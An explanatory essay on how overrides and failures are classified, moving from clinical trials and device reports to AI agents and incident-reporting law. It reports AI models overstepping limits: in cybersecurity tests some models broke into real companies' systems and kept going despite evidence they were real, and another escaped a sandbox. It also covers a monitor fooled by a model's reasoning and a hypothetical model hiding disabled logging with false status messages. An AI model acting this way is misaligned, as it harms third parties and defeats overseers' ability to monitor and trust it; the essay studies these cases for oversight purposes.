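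Having a central committee review local doctors' assessments often doesn't change a trial's results. In a trial of 4,881 patients who had suffered a minor stroke or a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain, committee review did not substantially change the estimated effect of treatment, according to *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process*. A trial of nitric oxide in stroke had a similar result for harms, according to *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial's safety results*. *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes* describes a blinded trial of a drug for stomach and gullet cancer in which the committee disagreed with local doctors on 8 of 147 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly the disease progressed in the two groups, was 0.39 with the local assessments and 0.40 with the committee's.

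These results are good evidence against recoding everything by default. The reason is partly arithmetical. A trial compares two groups, and some mistakes cancel out if they are equally common in both. Suppose a harm truly affects 100 of every 1,000 patients on a drug and 50 of every 1,000 on placebo:

| Coding | Drug | Placebo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every event correct | 100 | 50 | 2.0 |
| Coders miss 20% of events in both groups | 80 | 40 | 2.0 |
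| Coders wrongly add 50 events to each group | 150 | 100 | 1.5 |
| Coders miss 40% of events on the drug only | 60 | 50 | 1.2 |

Missing a fifth of the events in each group leaves the ratio of their event rates unchanged. False alarms pull that ratio toward 1, even when they are equally common in both groups. Mistakes that fall mainly on one group do the most damage, but they are much less likely when coders don't know who took the drug. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, also assume that error rates are typically equal across groups when assessors are blinded.

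A developer that reports overrides per 1,000 sessions usually has no comparison group. If its coders miss 20% of unsafe actions, the published rate is 20% too low, with no similar error in a second group to offset it. Comparing this year with last year helps only if the coders make the same mistakes in both years, and a new codebook or classifier can easily change those mistakes. The developer's coders also know whose product they are judging. The reassuring trials are therefore rather weak evidence about developers' codes, because their local doctors were mostly blinded and their results were comparisons between groups.

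Blinding makes little difference in some trials where everyone knew the treatment. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* found only a small difference between local and central assessments of whether cancer had progressed, and none for whether tumours had responded. But only about half of the reports that said they used both kinds of assessor gave both results, so the comparison may understate the difference. Other research has found that unblinded local assessors often exaggerate the effects of treatment.

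Recoding can also change a borderline result. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* found close agreement on deaths from heart disease, but more variation in hospital admissions for heart failure, which require more judgement. In one trial, PARAGON-HF, the result was borderline with the committee's codes and nominally positive with the local doctors' codes. The committee's codes weren't necessarily right, because committees tend to reject events when the paperwork is incomplete, which removes real events along with false ones. When other experts recoded the trial and accepted events that were probably genuine, the result was again positive.

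### Nine patients out of 331

A dispute over the drug Tavneos shows how much damage selectively re-adjudicating results can do, although the codes concerned whether the drug worked rather than whether it caused harm. ChemoCentryx, which Amgen later bought, tested Tavneos on a rare disease that inflames blood vessels. According to the FDA, the original analysis did not show that the drug was effective, so staff who knew which patients had received it "manipulated the results" and did not disclose the first analysis. RheumNow, a rheumatology news site, reports that they did this by having results re-adjudicated for 9 of the trial's 331 patients.

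The New England Journal of Medicine retracted the trial's main paper in June 2026 at the request of two of its authors, according to *FDA findings lead to medical journal paper retraction*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The FDA had already proposed withdrawing the drug's approval.

Amgen then paid the Duke Clinical Research Institute to recode the main outcomes without knowing which treatment each patient had received. Amgen (2026) reports that 61.4% of patients on Tavneos were in sustained remission after a year, compared with 52.4% on the standard steroid treatment. The adjusted difference was 9.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 19.9). Tavneos was still no worse than the steroid by the trial's standard, but, as RheumNow points out, the results no longer supported the claim that it was better at one year.

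The important questions are who selected the nine patients and what they knew. Each new code could have been defensible, and a committee's approval may have made the new codes look more rigorous than the old ones. But if a company reconsiders only the codes that hurt its result, the total will shift in its favour even if the coders are honest, because nobody reconsiders the mistakes that help it.

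### When the manufacturer investigates its own device

Medical devices are the closest parallel to AI systems whose developers assign the reason codes for human overrides. Once a device is on sale, there is usually no placebo group, and its manufacturer both reports problems and investigates them. US reports go into an FDA database called MAUDE, and hospitals, doctors and patients can file them too. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* describes each report as having an event type (malfunction, injury, death or other), a description of the event and a narrative in which the manufacturer can comment on the problem and its response. The manufacturer also files the conclusion of its investigation, which may be "use error".

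That conclusion can be both true and convenient. Suppose a nurse sets an infusion pump to 100 millilitres an hour when she means 10.0, because the decimal point on the screen is hard to see. She made an error, but a clearer screen might have prevented it, and other hospitals won't learn about the screen from a table that counts the event under "use error". In the case of the agent and the deleted folder, the label "missing context" similarly leaves out how the system's design may have contributed.

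The largest check of these codes looked at event type. The FDA requires reporters to file an event as a death if the device may have caused or contributed to one, or if the cause of death is unknown. In *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (2021), Lalani and colleagues used software to search almost three decades of reports for terms suggesting that a patient had died. The software flagged 290,141 reports, and reporters had filed 151,145 of them as deaths. The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 of the other flagged reports and found that 23% described a death.

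Applying the 23% rate to all the flagged reports implies about 31,552 deaths that were not coded as deaths. Adding these to the 151,145 that were gives a total of about 182,700, with 17% of them under other codes. The 17% is a better measure of how many deaths the codes missed than the 23%, which is the share of flagged reports that turned out to describe a death.

Some of those 31,552 reports may have been coded correctly, since a patient can die of something that clearly had nothing to do with the device. The search would also have missed deaths described in wording it wasn't designed to detect. Deaths are the only category in which the FDA routinely reviews every report, so a death filed as a malfunction may not get that review. Lalani and colleagues didn't check the manufacturers' motives or their conclusions about use error, so the study can't show how often a blamed user was at fault.

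Some errors in reports about AI devices count against the manufacturer. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that 91% of reports were coded as malfunctions and only two as deaths. Both deaths involved the same blood glucose monitor, which was not responsible for either, according to the reports. If so, neither report belonged in the category. With so few cases, correcting these two would reduce the recorded number of deaths to zero, and adding even one missed death to the original count would raise it by half.

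A bigger problem may be that "malfunction" fits AI poorly. *Descriptive analysis of postmarket surveillance data for hip implants* quotes the FDA's definition, which covers a device that fails to meet its performance specifications or to perform as intended. Suppose an AI system for reading X-rays is labeled as detecting 90% of fractures. When it misses one, it may be performing as specified. The hospital could report an injury if the patient was harmed, but if a radiologist caught the fracture in time, it is unclear whether the AI's miss is a malfunction. California's new rule on system failures raises the same question about a car that turns into too small a gap.

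More detailed codes exist, but they don't always help. The hip implant study found 167 different event codes in use for a single type of implant. For AI devices, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted reports into the 27 top-level device problems in the international regulators' terminology. One of these covers all software, including AI, so at that level a program that freezes and a model that gives a confident wrong answer can get the same code.

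### Doctors who explain their own overrides

When doctors override a drug interaction warning, they choose the reason code themselves, so the software's maker can't pick one that makes the software look good. But the codes are often little help in judging whether the warning was right.

Doctors override most drug interaction alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* counted 7,098 alerts at one hospital, of which doctors overrode 6,551 (92%). The most common reason they gave was that they would monitor the patient (33%), followed by that they would adjust the dose (27%) and that the patient had already tolerated the combination (26%). They gave no reason for 13% of overrides. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found similar reasons elsewhere. The reasons vary far more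 in wording than in substance, as Wright and colleagues' 177 distinct reasons show.

A clinician who overrides a warning with the reason "will monitor" accepts that the warning had some merit, while one who enters "patient has already tolerated combination" suggests that it was unnecessary for this patient. Someone trying to improve the software should treat these two reasons very differently. If a hospital counts both simply as overrides, it will conclude that the warnings are nearly useless.

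Reviewers have mostly asked whether the override was appropriate, not whether the stated reason was true. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* judged 158 of 496 overrides in primary care (32%) inappropriate because the drug combination put the patient at increased risk or made a drug less effective. Doctors had chosen "will monitor as recommended" for 218 of the 496. A doctor might sincerely intend to monitor a patient who should never have received the combination, or might override a harmless warning and pick a false reason. Wright and colleagues found that about 4% of reasons could not apply to a drug interaction, which is closer to a measure of accuracy but misses false reasons that are plausible. To check a promise to monitor, a reviewer would have to look in the patient's record for the blood test or heart tracing that should have followed.

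The reviewer's standard makes a large difference too. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a teaching hospital where doctors overrode 88% of the most severe warnings. Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of them, a tenth of the share judged inappropriate in primary care. The hospital's doctors may have had better grounds for overriding, because the software produced many false alarms, partly by ignoring patients' individual test results. But the pharmacists were also deciding whether to ask a colleague to change a prescription, and a reviewer who only has to rate an override may well object to a risk that a pharmacist would not raise.

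## How do AI companies classify interruptions and failures of their agents?

Doctors who override a warning usually pick the reason themselves, but people who interrupt a coding agent just press a key and perhaps type a new instruction. Researchers then have to infer the reason from the session. For its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic sampled 500,000 user interruptions and 500,000 turns that the agent completed. Claude assigned the reasons after reading the surrounding session, and staff cleaned up the resulting groups.

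| Why users interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped by itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
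| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To change requirements mid-task | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |
| Not listed | 32% | Not listed | 8% |

The listed reasons cover 68% of interruptions and 92% of the agent's own stops, and Anthropic says the list isn't exhaustive. The unlisted interruptions, about 160,000 in the sample, are as numerous as those in the largest category. They may have hundreds of mundane, unrelated reasons, or Claude may often have been unable to infer a reason. Anthropic gave Claude options such as "not inferable", but the table doesn't show how often Claude used them.

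### What "corrections" could contain

None of the five reasons for interrupting Claude is specifically about safety. If a user stopped the agent from deleting the wrong folder, the event must be under one of these headings or among the unlisted 32%. "Missing technical context or corrections" seems the most likely place. The same heading could cover a user who stopped Claude because it was about to:

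- overwrite a file that the user still needed
- change a live database instead of a test copy
- edit something the user had told it not to touch
- send a password or private data to an outside service
- switch off a failing test so that its code appeared to work

The study doesn't show that the category contains any of these. Much of it may be as harmless as a user pointing out that the project uses an older version of a library, but a reader can't tell, because both kinds of event would have the same code. "Excessive" is also ambiguous. An agent that rewrites 40 files when asked to change one may be wasting the user's time or exceeding its permission.

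Dangerous events could also be too rare to show up in a table like this. If one in every thousand interruptions under "corrections" prevented serious harm, there would be 160 such events in the sample, or 0.03% of all interruptions. Some kinds of failure were rare in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which sorted 3,211 failed runs under 26 detailed labels. A random sample of 50 runs contained 81% of the labels on average, but finding 99% of them took 2,000 runs. Anthropic's table lists only common reasons, although its sample is large enough to contain rare ones.

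For a different dataset in the same study, Claude scored the risk of almost a million individual actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, on a scale from 1 to 10. It also judged that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible. The table of interruptions has no risk scores. Scoring the actions that users stopped would show how often people interrupt something risky, without anyone having to decide who was at fault.

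### Checking Claude's codes

With 500,000 interruptions, chance would move the 32% figure by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Misclassified interruptions could move it much further. The AI classifier in *SWE-chat* often disagreed with the human annotators, although it used a different model and codebook from those behind the 32% figure.

Anthropic says it validated its classifications against internal data where possible, but that privacy constraints prevented it from manually inspecting the underlying user data. The main text gives no accuracy figure for the interruption reasons, but it describes a manual check of another classification, whether a person was involved in an agent's action. Claude was nearly always right when it found that nobody was involved, but it sometimes found that a person was involved when nobody was. This error makes human oversight look more common than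 it is, so Anthropic treats its estimate as an upper bound.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, compared some of Claude's codes with automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions that Claude labelled as creating or modifying code showed code changes in those records. This is good evidence that Claude can identify what kind of work a session involved, but much weaker evidence that it can identify why something went wrong, for which there is no automatic record.

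That study also rated how much evidence of failure each session contained, such as errors, failed tests, repeated attempts and objections from the user. This seems sensible, because it records that a session ran into trouble without assigning a cause. But Claude rated users' expertise partly by whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them, so the same correction could count as evidence of both failure and an expert user. The two ratings therefore aren't independent, which complicates the finding that experts recover from trouble more often than novices (15% of troubled sessions compared with 4%, by the strictest measure of success).

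Both studies describe one company's products, and Anthropic warns that agents built on other models may show different patterns. Another developer's figures would be comparable only if that developer used the same codebook and counted the same kinds of override.

### Refusals, undone changes and fewer interventions

Interrupting an agent is only one way to override it. A new user who approves every action might see a request to delete the "backup_old" folder and click "No". An experienced user who lets the agent run might press stop, as in the original example. Someone who was away from the screen might restore the folder from a copy an hour later. The agent made the same mistake in all three cases, but a count of interruptions would probably include only the second. If the user restored the folder outside Claude Code, the agent's log might not show that anything went wrong.

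Classifying interruptions matters because people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic thinks experienced users watch for problems instead of approving each step, which seems plausible.

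Interruptions may partly replace refusals as users gain experience. For example, a new user might refuse 8 actions and interrupt 5 times per 100 turns, then a year later refuse 2 and interrupt 9 times. The interruption rate would almost double, but total overrides would fall from 13 to 11.

Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 3.3 times per Claude Code session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August. Claude may have made fewer mistakes, but staff may also have learned to give clearer instructions, started to watch less closely, or used Claude for shorter or different sessions. Anthropic reports that success on the hardest internal tasks doubled over the same months, so inattention is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, Claude also judged whether those tasks had succeeded, and the intervention figure may cover all sessions rather than only the hardest tasks.

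The average also doesn't show which kinds of intervention became less common. It could have fallen just as far if staff had to supply missing context less often but still stopped unsafe actions as often in December as in August.

### Which step caused the failure?

Even with a complete log, it can be hard to tell why an agent failed. Suppose a user asks a team of agents to order 40 chairs for "next Friday". At step 2, a planning agent takes this to mean the coming Friday, but the user meant the one after. At step 5, a checking agent approves the plan. At step 6, a buying agent places an order that nobody can cancel. The user's wording was ambiguous, and any of the three agents could have asked which Friday the user meant.

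The buying agent made the last visible error, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that blaming the last visible error "confuses detection with cause" and recommends attributing a failure to the first upstream error that the record can support. Researchers have tried to define this idea precisely, but their definitions don't always identify the same cause.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call an agent's mistake decisive if the failed run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step and the later steps changed accordingly. When a run contains several decisive mistakes, they select the earliest. In the case of the chairs, this is the planning agent's misreading at step 2.

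*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead attributes a failure to the earliest step after which every feasible continuation would have failed. That is the buying agent's step 6, because an agent could still have noticed the date until the order went through. Neither definition attributes the failure to the checking agent, although improving the check might be the most useful fix.

Both definitions require a counterfactual replay, which human coders usually have to do in their heads. They also assume that someone has noticed the failure. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, about 75% of failures produced no error signal, and the system returned a plausible-looking but unusable answer. A user who accepts such an answer won't override the agent, so there is no event to code.

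Researchers also remove some failures before they assign causes. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excludes failures that its annotators attribute to infrastructure instead of the agent. This makes sense when testing how well a method finds an agent's mistakes. If a developer excluded the same failures from its published failure rate, the exclusion would work as a benign code, and readers would need to know how many failures it removed.

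### How accurate are AI classifiers?

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that had tried to answer research questions. Three experts spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and the three discussed those until they agreed. When AI models tried the same task, their best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

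Those models are now old. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five much newer ones from OpenAI and Anthropic on logs from the same dataset:

| | Short logs (9 steps on average) | Long logs (29 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct agent | 57–67% | 57–82% |
| Correct step | 43–52% | 25–39% |

This is a large improvement, though the comparison isn't exact because the newer test seems to have used only part of the dataset. The percentages imply 28 long logs, so each log accounts for almost 4 percentage points. Identifying the agent is easier than identifying the step, partly because an agent can act many times in one log, so a classifier that picks the wrong step can still name the right agent.

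Some of the remaining errors may be reasonable disagreements about what caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that many failures have no single correct cause. Three experts independently examined 289 logs and flagged every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the flagged steps, only 16% were flagged by all three experts, and 56% were flagged by just one. The experts disagreed partly because they had different views of what the agents should have done. An analyst who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will blame a different step from one who thinks starting with code was fine.

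The experts probably disagreed partly because they could flag as many steps as they liked and had no guidance on which approach to prefer. A stricter codebook would surely have increased agreement, but partly by limiting them to one interpretation. The discussions behind Who&When have a similar effect, because the final label doesn't show that the experts once disagreed.

In and colleagues therefore scored AI models on how well they ranked the steps that most experts had flagged, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The best model scored 0.79 on short logs, where random guessing scored 0.31, and 0.44 on long logs, where random guessing scored 0.13. They conclude that earlier tests made AI classifiers look worse than they were. This seems right for short logs, but 0.44 still leaves a lot of room for error on long ones, and many of the failures that matter most will have long logs.

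Coders may find it easier to agree on the type of failure than on the step that caused it. MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, has 14 types in three groups: poor specifications, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results. Its human coders reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They had refined the definitions over several rounds to improve agreement, which helps explain the high figure. But MAST classifies a whole run, as In and colleagues point out, so it doesn't identify the step that caused the failure.

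One practical approach is to use several AI classifiers and have people review their disagreements. *ReCast* (2026) had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic identify the step that caused each of 1,496 failures. All three agreed on 766 (51%), two agreed on 346 (23%), and the other 384 (26%) went to manual review. This avoids much of the manual review, but nobody routinely checks the cases where the models agree, and all three could make the same mistake.

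### The model or its surroundings

Developers often need to know whether the model caused a failure. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assigns each failure to the model, the harness (the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools), the environment the model works in, or the grader that marks its work. The choice affects published safety figures, since only failures assigned to the model clearly count against it.

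Researchers tested AI classifiers on 50 failures that people had already coded. The median record was 286,000 tokens (words or word fragments) long. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 after one attempt, on a measure that penalizes both missed and wrong labels and has a maximum of 1. Its score rose to 0.61 when the researchers repeatedly told it to challenge its diagnosis and look for evidence it hadn't examined, but only to 0.48 when they asked it to reconsider. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, either instruction raised the score from 0.36 to 0.57.

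Raj and colleagues think that classifiers tend to settle on a plausible cause before reading enough of the record. But on short logs, where the models had already seen most of the evidence, more questioning often made them abandon a correct answer. A developer can therefore change the assigned codes by changing how long the classifier searches, even if it keeps the same model and codebook.

### One incident, two causes

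In 2026, Anthropic had to choose between attributing a failure to the model and attributing it to the model's environment, after Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model was told to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers and that it had no internet access. It did have access, because the test environments, which an outside partner had built, were misconfigured.

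In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", on the grounds that the test had misled the models into treating real systems as part of a simulation. But it criticized how far one model, Claude Mythos 5, had gone.

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident and revised the July interpretation. Anthropic now found two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in ways that justified what it was doing. The other was recklessness, in which a model kept pursuing its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements for its July conclusions about their beliefs.

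| Model | July account | September assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation | Ignored strong evidence that the systems were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognized that its target was real but continued | Assumed that it was allowed to attack a real company and almost never questioned this |
| Internal research model | Stopped when it realized that its target was real | Stopping may have been luck, since it usually continued in replays |

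"Misconfiguration" and "misaligned behavior" can both be correct codes for the same incident. If the test environments had been sealed, the models would not have reached real companies through them. Even with the open connection, the models would have done much less harm if they had stopped at the first good evidence that a target was real. Fixing the misconfiguration requires better isolation of tests, while fixing the misaligned behavior requires changes to training. A table that allowed only one cause per incident would leave out one of these problems.

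Extending Zhang and colleagues' rule to the whole system wouldn't resolve the question, because the rule selects the earliest decisive error and the misconfiguration came before the models did anything. The rule would attribute the failure to the misconfiguration however badly a model behaved afterwards.

A separate incident helps to distinguish the two causes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain those actions. The tests were different, but this somewhat supports the September interpretation.

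Anthropic's own experiments support this more directly. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the preceding conversation. The copies judged 79% of these outputs likely to have come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in its written reasoning in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

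Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. At one decision point, stronger signs that the systems were real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that they might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as before. The model abandoned its original plan in every replay only when it received an unambiguous message that it was connected to a live system on the public internet. If it had acted out of a sincere belief that it was in a simulation, the less explicit signs should have had more effect on its actions.

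Such replays have some of the same limitations as Google's. In the longer ones, another Claude model had to invent the responses of outside systems. AI graders then classified the results, and staff could not check all of them by hand. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, which is reasonable because a grader's errors are likely to be similar in both conditions.

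The replays changed the interpretation of the internal research model's behavior most. In July, Anthropic cited the model's decision to stop as grounds for cautious optimism. When Anthropic later replayed that moment, the model stopped only about 5% of the time. The July account was accurate, but one run was poor evidence of how the model usually behaves.

### When the agent's explanation sways the coder

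The September assessment also shows how an agent can influence the reason code it is given. Anthropic tested whether an AI monitor that reviews transcripts afterward would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Supervisors in Dallas had made a similar mistake when they closed cases based on the controller's account without replaying the recordings.

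Hiding the agent's reasoning from the classifier won't always help. The monitor would have flagged the internal research model's incident, but probably only because the model noticed and described the harm. It may be best to have one classifier code the actions alone and another code the full transcript, and to keep both results. A large difference between them would be a good reason for a person to review the case.

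Developers also have to find an incident before they can code it. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed the fourth incident because the company had overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. Anthropic then ran an initial scan of 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found no other incidents of similar severity, which is reassuring, but the result again depends on Claude's judgement.

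The July post had also contrasted these incidents with one that OpenAI disclosed that month. OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test and then entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic pointed out that its own models had used a connection that was already open. That is an important difference in how the models got out, but it is little help in judging how they behaved once they reached real systems, which was the main subject of Anthropic's later criticism.

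According to Raj and colleagues, investigators of the OpenAI incident examined more than 70,000 agent messages and files, and on each pass they found evidence they had missed earlier. The first classification of a long incident should therefore probably be provisional. Anthropic wanted to disclose its incidents quickly and published its first classification a week after it began its review. It later changed the code to one that reflected worse on its models, explained why, and agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent evaluation organization. But the public had only the milder classification for more than a month.

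## When does a developer gain by choosing a milder code?

A developer can gain from a milder code when its permits, sales, legal bills or employees' careers depend on how it classifies an event. Developers don't always stay with the mildest code they can defend, though. Anthropic eventually gave its 2026 test incidents a harsher classification than the one it first chose.

### What depends on the code

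Permits are probably the largest stake for a self-driving company. One of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. The company had already arranged to meet the head of the California DMV the next day about expanding its fleet in the city, according to an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with another regulator. Three weeks after the crash, the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits.

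Public rankings can depend on a few codes. In *Apple more than doubled road tests of autonomous cars in 2020*, Gurman and Welch (2021) reported that Apple's cars went 145 miles per disengagement in 2020, up from 118 in 2019, and wrote that this suggested the technology had improved. Apple had reported 130 disengagements in 18,805 miles, and had already changed its criteria for reporting them at least once. If it had judged another 29 takeovers reportable, the rate would have been about the same as in 2019.

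Investors and courts also care about causes. General Motors, which owned about 79% of Cruise's holding company, scaled back its plans for self-driving cars after the crash, and Cruise laid off about a quarter of its staff, according to Fortune (2024). Cruise also paid the pedestrian $8 million, according to SFist's *Cruise fined $112,500 by CPUC over pedestrian dragging incident* (2024). It is unclear from these figures how much of the damage a milder code would have prevented.

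Release decisions may depend on benchmarks that a developer sets for itself. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a 2024 settlement between Cruise and the federal road safety regulator, required Cruise to report which benchmarks it would need to meet before expanding its operations and which would require it to cut them back. If a company allows itself two serious software failures a month, it can keep expanding after a third by coding that one as "actions of other road users".

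Staff may be judged on their error counts, as a former manager of the Dallas radar facility reportedly was. An employee judged this way can gain from choosing a milder code even if the company would be better off with the true one.

### Two legal definitions

A code can also decide whether the law requires a report. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). It covers developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*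 (2025), recognizes four kinds of incident:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), or changes to or theft of the weights, resulting in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

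The threshold for a catastrophic risk is high. There must be a risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. It must do so by giving expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

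Under the last condition, it matters whether anyone was supervising. If a person approved an agent's first step and then left, a developer might label the session "supervised" and argue that a later cyberattack didn't qualify. An AI classifier that sometimes wrongly reports human involvement, as Claude did in Anthropic's check, could also exclude an event from this part of the definition.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. The certification company AI CERTs gives a similar list. The Act's definition is broader than California's, since harm to one person can be enough.

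The Act's general reporting duty, in Article 73, covers high-risk AI systems. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the main rules for these systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

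Article 73 is in a different part of the Act. Provisions that the amendments did not postpone began to apply on August 2, 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and these probably include Article 73. But it will have little effect until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk also apply. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

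Neither California's definition nor the EU's covers most overrides, whichever code the developer chooses. Three of California's four categories require actual harm, and the EU's definition does too, except for breaches of fundamental rights. If a user stops an agent just before it causes serious harm, the event usually meets neither definition.

Even some successful attacks fall outside SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law didn't cover the 2026 OpenAI hack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. Under the law's text, a break-in that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage can be covered only if the model deceived its own developer.

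The California rules may soon change. In August 2026, OpenAI asked the state to expand SB 53's safeguards, according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026). The following month, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to develop new safety plans, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

### "During an evaluation" and "user error"

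Suppose a developer is testing how well a new model can hack into computers. The model switches off the software that records its actions, then sends the developer false status messages to hide this. An employee enters the context of the incident as "evaluation", and a colleague who sees this concludes that no report is due.

That conclusion is probably wrong. SB 53 exempts only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and this one was designed to measure hacking. The same deception could have different legal consequences in different settings:

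| What the model was doing when it deceived its developer | Is a report due under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| Taking a test of whether it would disable monitoring | No |
| Taking a test of its hacking ability | Probably, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Writing software for the developer's staff | Yes, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

A codebook with a single code for "evaluation" can't distinguish the first two rows. A developer could also argue that any hacking test is partly designed to reveal deception. Writing down the test's purpose before any incident would help, because the developer couldn't then adjust it to fit what happened. The developer also has to judge whether the catastrophic risk increased "materially", which would be even harder for an outsider to check.

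"User error" could play a similar role under the EU's rules. Suppose an AI system ranks emergency calls by urgency. Its form has a field for chest pain that defaults to "no". A dispatcher forgets to change it, the system gives the call a low priority, and the caller dies before an ambulance arrives.

The dispatcher did make a mistake. If the company records only "user error", it may conclude that its system did not lead to the death and that it has nothing to report. But the definition includes indirect causes, and a form that assumes callers have no chest pain is plausibly an indirect cause. If the company also records the default setting as a cause, it has a much weaker case for not reporting. "User error" is accurate either way, so an auditor who checked only whether the code was true would miss the omitted cause.

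### A simple model of the payoff

Suppose a company gains B by giving an event a milder code than it deserves. An auditor examines the event with probability a. If the auditor examines it, the chance of detecting and proving the miscoding is d, and the company then pays a penalty P. The expected penalty is a × d × P, so miscoding pays when:

B > a × d × P

If B is $1 million, P is $20 million and d is one half, the expected penalty is $10 million multiplied by a. The company gains from miscoding if auditors examine fewer than 10% of cases. At an audit rate of 5%, its net gain is $500,000 on average.

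These numbers are invented, but changing them shows which parts of the model matter most:

| Gain B | Penalty P | Chance of proof d | Audit rate at which miscoding stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $20 million | 50% | 10% |
| $1 million | $20 million | 5% | 100% |
| $1 million | $1 million | 50% | None is high enough |

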